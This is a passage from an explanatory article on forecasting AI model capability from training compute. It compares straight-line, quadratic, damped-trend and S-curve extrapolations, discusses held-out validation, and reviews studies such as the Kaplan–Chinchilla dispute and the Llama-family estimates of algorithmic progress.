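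K therefore has to come from outside the data set, perhaps from similar benchmarks that cover a wider range of compute, or from a theory of the curve's shape. For example, if a percentage score follows a logistic curve whose steepest slope is 12.5 points per tenfold step, its second derivative never exceeds about 2.4. That is close to the example's value, so an ordinary logistic curve can bend this much.

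### Where to start the forecast

The forecast so far has followed the fitted line from the middle of the data, and at 10²⁷ FLOP it is 14.7 points too high. The line is already 2.7 points too high at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the data end. There it rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the curve's slope is 6, and this difference adds 8 points by 10²⁷ FLOP. The remaining 4 points arise because the curve continues to flatten beyond the data.

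A forecaster can start from the largest model's score instead of the line and add the fitted slope for each further tenfold increase in compute. This removes the error from the line missing that model's score. Fitting the slope to only the models at the top of the compute range also reduces the error from the line's slope differing from the curve's slope there. The data can't remove the error from the curve bending further beyond the largest model.

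These remedies make the forecast noisier because they rely on fewer models. The table compares the remedies for the example's thirty models. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise.

| Forecast for 10²⁷ FLOP | Average prediction | Bias | Noise (SD) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all thirty | 78.6 | 14.6 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| Largest model's score plus the slope from all thirty | 76.0 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
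| Line through the top fifteen | 72.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Line through the top eight | 70.1 | 6.1 | 14.0 | 15.3 |

The line through the top eight has the least bias but the largest typical error. The line through the top fifteen has the smallest typical error here, but if the true mean were straight, none of the lines would be biased and the line through all thirty would have by far the smallest error. The best choice also depends on the amount of data. With 300 models over the same range, the line through the top quarter would have a typical error of about 8 points, compared with about 9 for the top half. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025) recounts how statisticians have weighed bias against variance when planning experiments since Box and Draper in 1959.

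Given a value of K, the forecaster can choose the cutoff that makes the bias-aware interval shortest. For K = 2, that cutoff keeps about the top twenty models and shortens the half-width only from 20 points to 18. The length of Armstrong and Kolesár's interval doesn't depend on the scores, so the forecaster can choose the cutoff before looking at them. Trying several cutoffs and keeping the most attractive forecast would invalidate the interval.

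A forecast that starts from the newest model also depends on how much of that model's noise carries over to its successors. Suppose the newest model scores 66 at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10 points above the mean for that compute, and 60% of the noise variance is common to its family, as in the earlier illustration. A successor in the same family should then score about 6 points above the mean for its own compute, while a model from an unrelated developer should score about the mean.

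Forecasters also tend to start from the highest-scoring model, whose score is partly luck. The best of eight models with about the same compute will, on average, score 7 points above their mean. Extending the fitted slope from that score would raise the overprediction at 10²⁷ FLOP from the line's 12 points to 19.

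## When a straight line forecasts better than a curve

A forecaster who suspects a bend can fit a curve instead of a line. In the invented example, a quadratic, score = a + bx + cx², is a natural choice because the true mean has that form. OLS can fit it too, with one more coefficient to estimate. Over many samples, its forecasts for 10²⁷ FLOP average 64, the true value, so it removes the line's bias. But the individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 10.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the line. In more than a third of samples, the fitted curve peaks before 10²⁷ FLOP.

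### Bias against variance

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses the standard decomposition of the expected squared error in predicting a new score:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the forecast.

The noise variance is the same for every method, so the comparison can omit it. The line's typical error is 14.9 points and the quadratic's is 10.9. The quadratic is the better choice here, although the line is closer to the truth in about one sample in five.

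With half the curvature, the true mean is 40 + 10x − 0.5x² and reaches 72 at 10²⁷ FLOP. The line's bias falls to 7.3 points and its typical error to 8.0, so it forecasts better than the quadratic despite having the wrong shape. The quadratic's typical error is still 10.9, because its variance depends on the noise and the compute levels, not on how much the true curve bends.

### The break-even rule

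The point at which the two methods are equally good has a simple form. Let q be the gap, at the target, between x² and the straight line that best fits x² over the data. For the thirty models and a target of x = 4, q is 16 − 1.4 = 14.6. The quadratic's forecast equals the line's forecast plus ĉq, where ĉ is the estimated curvature. With equally large noise everywhere, ĉ is uncorrelated with the line's forecast, so the variances add up. The line omits the term cq, which becomes its bias. The expected squared errors are therefore

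line: Var(line) + q²c²

quadratic: Var(line) + q² SE(c)².

The line does better whenever |c| < SE(c), that is, when the true curvature is smaller in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate. The distance q cancels, so if the true curve is quadratic, the same method is better at every level of compute. Extrapolating further increases the difference between the two methods' expected errors.

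In the example, SE(c) is 0.72, between the full curvature of 1 and the halved curvature of 0.5. With thirty models, a quadratic is therefore justified only if the gain per tenfold step changes by more than about 1.4 points (2 × 0.72) from one step to the next.

Wu, Harris and McAuley proved the general condition for leaving out several terms at once. Shmueli gives this condition and lists what favours the simpler model: noisy data, small omitted coefficients, a small sample, a narrow range, and highly correlated explanatory variables. In the example, with thirteen models or fewer over the same four tenfold steps, the line would forecast better even at full curvature. At half curvature, the quadratic would need about 67 models to forecast as well as the line. Spreading the thirty models over two tenfold steps instead of four would quadruple SE(c) to 2.9.

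The rule's assumption that the true curve stays quadratic beyond the data favors the quadratic fit. If the mean instead follows a straight line after 10²⁵ FLOP and reaches 68, the typical errors are 11.0 points for the line and 11.6 for the quadratic. If it levels off near 56, they are 22.8 points for the line and 13.5 for the quadratic.

### Why tests for curvature miss the bend

Forecasters don't know the true c, so they often test for a bend. In the simplest test, they divide the estimated quadratic coefficient by its standard error and conclude that the relation bends if the ratio is above about 2.05 or below about -2.05. When the true relation is straight, this test wrongly finds a bend 5% of the time. With the example's thirty models, it detects the real bend only about 27% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 135 models over the same range.

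Other tests do no better here. Ramsey's RESET test adds powers of the fitted values to the regression and checks whether they improve the fit. When compute is the only explanatory variable, the squared fitted values are a quadratic in x, so adding only the square is equivalent to testing a quadratic term. Adding the cube as well lowers the detection rate to about 20%. Comparing the line with a flexible smooth curve, such as a spline, can reveal bends of any shape but is less sensitive to any particular one. With four extra terms instead of one, the detection rate is about 14%. The slopes of the lower and upper halves of the data differ by 4.1 points per tenfold step, with a standard error of 3.1.

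Failing to find significant curvature is therefore weak evidence for a straight line. It happens in 95% of samples if the true relation is straight and in 73% if it is the example curve. Someone who considered the two equally likely beforehand should raise their probability of a straight line only from 50% to 57%.

Testing for curvature first and then choosing a line or a curve also forecasts poorly. In the example, its typical error is 14.7 points, hardly better than always using the line. The test usually misses the bend, and when it detects one, that is because noise has exaggerated it. In those samples the estimated curvature averages nearly twice the true value, and the forecasts average about 52 instead of 64.

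### Holding out the largest models

Cross-validation checks predictions directly instead of testing for significance. The analyst usually divides the models at random into five or ten groups, leaves out one group at a time, and predicts its scores from a fit to the rest. This tests interpolation, because nearly every left-out model lies between others in compute. For a new model at one of the thirty compute levels in the example, the typical error, now including the model's own noise, is 5.3 points with the line and 5.2 with the quadratic. A random split can therefore barely distinguish the two methods, even though their typical errors at the target of 10²⁷ FLOP are 15.7 and 12.0 points.

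Environmental scientists have the same problem when they predict conditions in regions without measurements. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) recommends matching the validation to where the predictions will be used. For a forecast at larger compute, that means fitting to the smaller models and testing the predictions on the largest ones.

Testing on a random split of the runs and testing on the runs with the most compute can rank methods differently. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tried both on nine sets of training runs, measuring the typical error in the logarithm of loss. On TinyStories, a set of small language models trained on simple stories, their own formula had a lower error than an older one by Muennighoff and colleagues under random splits (0.076 versus 0.084). When they held out the runs with the most compute,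 the older formula had the lower error (0.079 versus 0.183). On runs from the Chinchilla study of language models, the older formula did better under random splits and theirs did better on the held-out high-compute runs. On the other seven sets, the ranking did not reverse.

A hold-out test is biased towards simple shapes. Suppose the forecaster fits the example's 22 smaller models and predicts the eight above 10²⁴ FLOP. The typical error for a single score is 6.9 points with the line and 8.3 with the quadratic, so the test would usually favour the line, although the quadratic is better for the real forecast. Fitting fewer models over a shorter range raises SE(c) to 1.6, above the break-even point. The line overpredicts the eight models by 3.6 points on average, which hints at a downward bend, but that average has a standard deviation of 3.3.

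How far the test extrapolates also matters. In the example, the target lies beyond the data by half the length of the data's range, so a test at the same relative distance would fit models up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP and predict those near 10²⁵. Averaging over all held-out models can also hide failures. *Skaling* (2026) grouped its held-out runs by the ratio of training text to model size and found that the older Chinchilla formula was off by 3.5% in the best-balanced group, an error that the pooled figure did not show.

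A forecast is best tested on models that haven't been trained yet. With existing data, a forecaster who tries many functional forms against the same held-out models and keeps the one that predicts them best has in effect used those models for fitting. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The formula predicted all five losses to within 1%.

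Held-out errors can also give the forecast a margin of error. Bryant and Liu sort the runs along the axis they want to extrapolate, fit the lowest 40%, and record the errors in predicting the rest. They then raise the cutoff by 5% and repeat until it passes 85%. The middle 90% of the errors gives the interval. Unlike the usual prediction interval, this one allows for the fitted curve having the wrong shape, but it pools errors from short and long extrapolations and assumes that the next extrapolation will resemble them. With thirty models, the same few large ones would appear in most of the errors.

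### Averaging a line and a curve

A forecaster who can't tell whether the line or the quadratic is right can average the two forecasts. The average has half of the line's bias and half of the noise from estimating c. The table gives typical errors at 10²⁷ FLOP for thirty models, with different amounts of true downward curvature.

| Fall in gain from one tenfold step to the next (points) | Line | Quadratic | Test first, then choose | Equal average |
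|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| 2 (the example) | 14.9 | 10.9 | 14.7 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 15.8 |

The average beats both of its components in the middle two rows and beats testing first in every row. It can fail badly only if the curve bends sharply, and the forecaster is then more likely to see the bend.

The ideal weight on the quadratic is c² / (c² + SE(c)²), or 66% in the example, but using it would lower the typical error only from 9.5 to 9.1, and it depends on c, which is unknown. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews five decades of research in which simple averages repeatedly outperformed averages with more sophisticated weights, which most explanations attribute to errors in estimating the weights. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in a forecasting contest on 100,000 time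 series were combinations.

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, found broader support for simple methods in 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 84% of the comparisons, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or better. In the papers with usable figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average. Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude. They define a simple method as one its users can understand, however many variables it has. Many users would understand a quadratic, so the review provides little evidence on whether lines forecast better than quadratics. Two studies it cites, by Schnaars and by Meade and Islam, are more relevant. In both, complex curve-fitting was no more accurate than simple extrapolation.

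Later results favor simple methods less consistently. The winning entry in the M4 forecasting competition combined statistical and machine-learning methods and was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark, which was also a combination of methods. But that entry could learn from a huge number of time series. A simple method looks safer for a forecaster who has data on only thirty AI models.

### Damping the trend

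Another compromise is to start with the fitted slope and shrink it as the forecast moves further from the data. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed the standard version. For h steps ahead,

forecast = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × current trend.

With φ = 1 the forecast is a straight line. With φ between 0 and 1, each step adds less than the one before, and the forecast approaches a ceiling.

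They tested the method on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series, choosing the damping parameter φ separately for each. The average error was 16.2%, against 18.1% for a linear trend. One step ahead, the errors were 8.3% and 8.7%, but eighteen steps ahead the linear trend's error was about 3 points higher, because straight lines tended to overshoot. In a later study of 3,003 series, *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) found that the fitting procedure chose some damping for 84% or 70% of them, depending on the starting values.

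In the example, each step can be a tenfold increase in compute. The fitted line is at 58.6 points at 10²⁵ FLOP and rises 10 points per step. Damping with φ = 0.8 reduces the next two gains to 8 and 6.4 points, for a forecast of 73. The typical error is 9.4 points, lower than the quadratic's, and the method doesn't require estimating curvature. If the true relation were straight, damping would raise the typical error from 3.2 to 6.3 points. If the relation bent upwards as sharply as the example bends downwards, damping would raise the error from 14.9 to 20.4 points.

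Damping therefore assumes that gains will shrink, which is reasonable for a percentage score but much less so for time horizons in hours. It doesn't always help with ordinary series either. In a subset of 111 series from the 1985 test, damping didn't improve forecasts on average for the yearly series, most of which had strong trends, and a rival system that damped every trend produced forecasts well short of the strong trends. Thirty scattered models can't determine φ any better than they determine c, so its value has to come from experience with other benchmarks. AI models plotted against compute are also not a time series, so the record of damped trends in business data applies to them only loosely.

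### S-curves with a known ceiling

An S-curve is a strong alternative to a line when the score has a known floor and ceiling. With both limits fixed, a logistic curve has two free parameters, a midpoint and a steepness, which is the same number as a line. It also can't predict a score outside those limits. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-curves to pass rates partly because such scores are bounded.

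Knowing the ceiling on a score may do little to improve a forecast while scores are far below it. Suppose the invented scores are percentages, with limits of 0% and 100%. The best-fitting logistic curve predicts about 77.5% at 10²⁷ FLOP, only a point below the line and still far above the true 64%. Knowing the ceiling doesn't reveal the bend in this example because the ceiling doesn't cause it. The choice between the line and the logistic curve matters more at much higher compute. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the line gives an impossible 109% and the logistic curve gives 93%.

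Forecasting with a curve becomes less reliable when the forecaster has to estimate its ceiling from the same data. Suppose we tune logistic curves with ceilings of 40 and 60 points to match one with a ceiling of 100, which reaches 3.9 points at 10²³ FLOP and 16.8 at 10²⁵. All three stay within about half a point of each other from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 10²⁷ they reach 33, 41 and 50 points. Statisticians call a quantity weakly identified if very different values of it fit the data almost equally well, as happens with a ceiling estimated before the curve bends.

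Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data show how fast an S-curve grows, but its ceiling only becomes visible as growth slows. The logistic formula hides this because it ties the late part of the curve to the early part. Three noise-free points would determine the whole curve, but only if the process really is logistic. They construct a family of S-curves that are identical until each reaches half its ceiling, so even unlimited perfect data from below that level could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to such data produces what they call "spurious certainty".

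Early estimates of a ceiling tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues observe that these estimates drift towards twice the current level, and that forecasts of peak oil production repeatedly placed the peak too early. *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitting programs often flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and it recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. A forecaster might therefore treat an early estimate as a lower bound, unless they have reason to expect progress to slow abruptly.

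The floor of a loss curve causes the same difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared formulas fitted to independent samples of 128 small training runs. The formulas agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on the floor the researchers allowed.

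Estimates of a curve's ceiling can be stable once the data include the slowdown. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted an S-curve to the share of problems a model had solved as training went on. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. The fastest gains came in the first few rounds, so the remaining data still included a long stretch of slowing growth.

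## Tests on controlled training runs

In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the training method fixed and vary only the compute. This removes most of the noise found among released models, and researchers can check a forecast by training for longer. The results hold only for that method, whereas anyone making forecasts about released models has to allow for changes in method.

Several recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that follows text prediction. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. Researchers often measure RL compute in GPU-hours, the number of chips times the hours they ran. Testing the model at intervals during a single run shows how its score changes as compute increases.

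### Two runs, each with a line and an S-curve

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a log-linear law, a straight line in the logarithm of compute, with a log-sigmoid law. Both RL runs started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. The researchers fitted both laws to scores from the first 200 steps, then continued the runs to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

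Three of the five benchmarks test mathematics (MATH500 and two years of the AIME competition), LiveCodeBench tests coding, and ACPBench tests planning. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fit explains, and the slopes are converted to points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Training problems | Benchmark | Slope of line | R², line | R², S-curve | Fitted ceiling of S-curve |
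|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH500 | 6.4 | 0.975 | 0.982 | 100% |
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 36.1% |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 0.920 | 0.942 | 26.2% |
| Maths | LiveCodeBench | 2.9 | 0.845 | 0.881 | 100% |
| Maths | ACPBench | 10.5 | 0.851 | 0.861 | 69.3% |
| Maths and code | MATH500 | 7.0 | 0.948 | 0.965 | 90.4% |
| Maths and code | AIME 2024 | 21.9 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 46.6% |
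| Maths and code | AIME 2025 | 10.9 | 0.973 | 0.962 | 35.8% |
| Maths and code | LiveCodeBench | 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.873 | 48.5% |
| Maths and code | ACPBench | 12.9 | 0.934 | 0.926 | 76.2% |

The two laws fit almost equally well. The S-curve has one more free parameter, but its R² is never more than 0.036 higher than the line's, and in three of the ten cases the line has the higher R². The line can fit better because the S-curve has to start from the model's score before RL, while the line's intercept is free.

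Cheng and colleagues also report an R² above 0.99 "on average" for both laws. Since no single benchmark reaches that level, the figure seems to come from fitting the average of the five scores. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual benchmarks, so a smooth average doesn't mean each benchmark is predictable.

### What happened at twice the compute

For the run with coding problems, the published coefficients give AIME 2024 scores of 45% on the line and 44% on the S-curve at 4,000 GPU-hours, near the end of the fitted range. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the forecasts are 52% on the line and 46% on the S-curve. For the mathematics-only run, they are 38% and 35% at 8,000 GPU-hours.

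After that, scores in the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line, while scores in the run with coding problems levelled off. In the run with coding problems, the S-curve gave better forecasts of later scores on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, and of the average, than the line, which overpredicted by a growing margin. Across both runs, mathematics scores mostly followed their fitted curves, while coding and planning scores were harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues show these comparisons in charts but don't give the size of the forecast errors.

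Doubling compute is a short extrapolation, covering 0.3 of a tenfold step, while the forecaster in the invented example has to cover two. With only one run of each kind, it isn't clear that the coding problems caused the levelling off. The mathematics-only run could also still level off later. But even over one doubling, an excellent fit to the earlier scores did not identify the better forecast.

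### Why both laws fit a short range

Cheng and colleagues also explain mathematically why both laws fit. In their simplified model of RL, the AI first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Let u be the probability that it picks a strategy that works on the training problem. Beyond some point in training, the AI carries out strategies as well as it ever will, and any further progress comes from picking better ones. If the penalty for drifting away from the original model is very small, then

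du/dC = k [u(1 − u)]²,

where C is the compute used since that point and k is a constant. Progress is slow when the AI rarely picks a working strategy and slow again when it nearly always does.

Suppose u rises from a to b over the fitted range. By the theorem, each law has coefficients that keep its error in the benchmark score to at most a constant times (b − a)² throughout that range. Halving the rise in u therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, much as it would for a line fitted to a quadratic curve.

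The researchers put the upper bounds on the error below 1% for rises of up to 30 percentage points. Their appendix includes a less favourable case, in which u goes from 65% to 95% and the bounds are 1.75% for the line and 4.9% for the S-curve. The real errors could be much smaller than these bounds, and neither the line nor the S-curve has the smaller bound in every case.

The same equation shows how wrong a line can be outside the range it was fitted to. Suppose u starts at 10% and some amount of compute raises it to 50%. Doubling that compute raises u to 90%, but doubling it again raises u only to 97%. A line through the 50% and 90% points, rising 40 points per doubling, would predict 130%.

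The theorem assumes a single training problem, working strategies that are all equally likely, and benefits that carry over to every benchmark question, but real RL runs are more complicated. The result gives a plausible reason why two different laws can fit the same short stretch of training. It doesn't show that either law describes training as a whole.

### Coefficients that describe only the fitted range

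The run with coding problems had the steeper fitted line on all five benchmarks, but it was also the run that levelled off. On AIME 2024, its slope was 21.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 13.0 for the other run. Cheng and colleagues warn that this difference in slope describes the fitted range, "not a sustained rate of improvement". A forecaster who extended both lines would have expected the gap between the runs to keep widening.

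The fitted ceilings need at least as much care. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics-only model scored 35.3% at step 200, but the fitting procedure set its ceiling at 100%, the highest value allowed, and put the midpoint of the rise beyond a million GPU-hours. The other run's ceiling on the same benchmark is 48.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% if measured in training steps. That model had already reached 36.7%, so switching between two reasonable measures of compute changes the predicted room for improvement from about 12 points to about 1.

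### A longer run with a visible bend

The fitted ceiling was much more stable in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. An S-curve fitted to scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run leveled off near 65%. The researchers also fitted a curve to a larger model's scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model's later scores stayed close to that curve up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

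The alternative they tested was a power law with a ceiling,

pass rate = A − D / C^B,

where A is the ceiling and B and D are positive constants. Fitted to the same range as the S-curve, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that ceiling to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. The power law found the right ceiling only when the researchers fitted it to high-compute data alone, such as scores between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours. It has no slow start, so the early part of an S-shaped rise distorts it. Well past the midpoint, the two formulas are nearly the same.

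The researchers left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because scores in that period often rose quickly or stalled before settling into a pattern. This choice hardly affected the result for the long training run. Including the early scores did not change the fitted ceiling of 64.5%, and fitting all 100,000 GPU-hours gave 65.5%. Three repeats of a shorter run had ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another. The early data affected the fit more for unstable training methods.

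This forecast was easier than it sounds because, according to the fitted S-curve, the model had made 93% of its total rise by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The extrapolation therefore covered only about a twentieth of the rise, after the slowdown was clear. By contrast, in the MATH500 fit for the mathematics-only Qwen run, the halfway point of the rise comes at about the end of the data.

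The study did not test a straight line in the logarithm of compute, but its coefficients allow a rough estimate of how one would have performed. A line fitted to the S-curve from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, weighting the logarithmic axis evenly, would reach 118% of the curve's total rise at 100,000 GPU-hours.

Two other results show the limits of forecasting from early scores. One widely used training method became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers ran past the length limit. A smooth curve fitted before then would not have predicted this, so the good forecasts apply to methods that stay stable, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will. Training on larger batches of answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, so a comparison at low compute would have favoured the smaller batches.

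### From lower loss to better scores

During text prediction, the first stage of training, loss improves more smoothly with compute than any other quantity. Many researchers therefore predict loss from compute first, and then predict benchmark scores from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the second step in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Using results for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, they looked for a relation between loss and scores that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of loss.

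Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, showed a linear trend. On some of the others, scores fell as loss improved, or changed direction partway. The rest had no clear trend, were too noisy, or had a sudden jump closer to an S-curve. These charts plot scores against loss, so the 39% doesn't measure how often scores are linear in the logarithm of compute.

Some trends also changed with the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the 2024 data but improved steadily in a second study, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a reading test, a trend was visible in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

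Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed a comparison between two sets of training text. Their figure of 39% comes from one collection of tasks and models, so it is not a general success rate. They suggest that better ways of measuring and fitting may make more tasks predictable. For now, they advise checking each task for a regular trend before relying on one.

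### How a log-log line misjudged the best model size

The best-known dispute of this kind was over how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50 in DeepMind's Chinchilla study. With ten times the compute, the first estimate calls for a model 5.4 times as large, and the second for one 3.2 times as large. With a thousand times the compute, the factors are 155 and 32. Developers who followed the first estimate trained models that were too large for their compute, on too little text.

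Each exponent is the slope of a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that much of the disagreement came from fitting such a line to a relation that curves. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to use, and had studied small models, with at most 1.5 billion other parameters. If N is the number of other parameters, Pearce and Song's approximation is

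total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3).

Embeddings make up about half of the total when N is 10 million, but less than 4% when it is 1.5 billion. Leaving them out therefore reduces the parameter counts of small models proportionally much more than those of large ones, and curves an otherwise straight relation. Pearce and Song's formula gives a local exponent of about 0.85 at 10 million parameters, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.53 at 1.5 billion, approaching 0.51 for very large models.

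Pearce and Song tested how a straight line fits this curve by simulating training runs from the Chinchilla loss formula, with 20 model sizes covering the range that Kaplan's team had used. When embeddings were excluded from the parameter count, the fitted exponent was 0.74 with the constants published in the Chinchilla study and 0.78 with constants that Epoch AI had re-estimated. Both are close to Kaplan's 0.73, although the formula that generated the data has an exponent of about 0.5 for total parameters. The fitted exponent was an average of the curve's local slopes, and it was high because most of the data came from the steep part.

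They also trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The error therefore came from combining small models with a parameter count that curved the relation at that scale, and then extending the line to much larger models, rather than from using small models alone.

Similar choices affected the estimated link between compute and loss. Kaplan's team found that loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla results imply an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 that applies only to the loss above the floor. When Pearce and Song fitted the simulated data without a floor or embeddings, they got 0.066 to 0.069, much closer to Kaplan's figure than to Chinchilla's.

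Counting doesn't explain the whole difference. According to Pearce and Song, Porian and colleagues repeated Kaplan's experiments around the same time and also found that counting was the largest cause. The next largest was a warm-up period that was too long for small models and made them look inefficient, followed by training settings that Kaplan's team had not fully tuned.

The Chinchilla formula can also extrapolate poorly. It adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, whereas the formula in *Skaling* lets the two interact. On one set of runs, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.992 within the fitted range, but its average error was 5.2% on three runs with about ten times the compute of any earlier run. The *Skaling* formula's average error on those three runs was 0.7%. On a second set of runs, the two errors were almost equal, at 2.5% for Chinchilla and 2.3% for *Skaling*.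 The *Skaling* formula implies that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power of about 0.46 on the first set and 0.55 on the second, both close to Hoffmann's 0.5.

The study also tested a simpler forecast on runs grouped by their ratio of text to model size. This forecast, a power law in compute plus a floor, fitted separately to each of 14 ratios, had an average error of 1.0% on the held-out runs, compared with 2.3% for a single Chinchilla formula.

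## Fits across released models

Released models differ in method as well as in compute. GPT-4 used far more compute than GPT-2, but OpenAI also had four more years of research to draw on. Fitting a line of capability against compute through both models attributes the entire improvement to compute.

### Compute and methods rise together

Suppose that all the models in a family, such as Llama 2, use the same methods. A simple equation for capability is then

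capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b,

where k is the gain per tenfold increase in compute and b measures how good the family's methods are. (In this section b is an intercept, not the fitted slope of earlier sections.) Three invented families, all with k = 6, show what happens when an analyst fits one line to everything:

| Family | Training compute (FLOP) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ | 20, 26, 32 |
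| Middle | 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ | 34, 40, 46 |
| Newest | 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ | 48, 54, 60 |

Each new family has methods worth 8 points more than the last, and its models use ten times the compute. OLS through all nine models gives a slope of 10, because better methods tend to come with more compute:

pooled slope = k + Cov(log compute, b) / Var(log compute) = 6 + 4.

The average scores at the five levels of compute are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, so the conditional mean is a straight line. Curvature therefore does not cause this error, and a test for curvature would not detect it.

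If only compute grows, the within-family slope k is the right one to use. Scaling up the newest family to 10²⁷ FLOP would give a score of 60 + 2 × 6 = 72. If better methods also keep adding 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, the largest model of a future family would score 88 at 10²⁷ FLOP. The pooled line predicts 80, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

An analyst can estimate k by giving each family its own intercept, so that only comparisons within families affect the slope. This makes the estimate less precise, because few families have several models with known compute, and each of those families covers a narrow range of compute.

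Changes in the pace of research can make the pooled relation curve even when every model family follows a straight line. Suppose developers start to increase compute by only half an order of magnitude per generation, while better methods still add 8 points. The largest models would then gain 22 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 14, so the returns to compute would seem to rise as compute growth slowed.

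### Estimates from the Llama families

Ho and colleagues apply the same equation to their combined capability score, which is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. They estimate k separately for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and take the average. They leave out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model and so benefit from compute not counted in their own training figure.

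With k fixed, each model's b is its capability minus k times its log compute. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. Dividing that rise by k gives the yearly reduction, due to newer methods, in the log compute needed for the same capability. The table gives k per tenfold increase in compute, converted from natural logarithms.

| Models used to estimate k | k per tenfold step | Yearly reduction in compute needed |
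|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 20-fold |
| Average of the three families | 0.39 | 6-fold |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.51 | 2.7-fold |

The pooled k is about 30% higher than the family average, and Ho and colleagues say it is biased upwards for the same reason as in the invented example. Its 95% interval, 0.44 to 0.55, is fairly narrow because the pooled fit uses many more models, but the interval excludes the family average.

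A rough check suggests that the family average is about right. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, it adds 0.7 × 0.39 ≈ 0.27 to capability each year. Adding 0.30 for better methods gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measure at the frontier. Without better methods, progress would have been about half as fast.

The estimate for methods is much less certain than this agreement suggests. It depends exponentially on 1/k, so Llama 3.1's modestly lower slope k implies a 20-fold yearly reduction in compute, with an interval from 7 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that slope but have no strong reason to exclude it. They also estimated the reduction directly, by comparing how much compute successive models of similar capability needed. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

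Their equation also assumes that better methods raise b without changing k. A new method could make the line steeper, helping little at 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal at 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain from compute would then depend on which generation of methods a model used, and a k estimated from older families would be too low for newer ones. Ho and colleagues did not have enough frontier models at different scales to test this.

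### A forecast that depends on a constant slope

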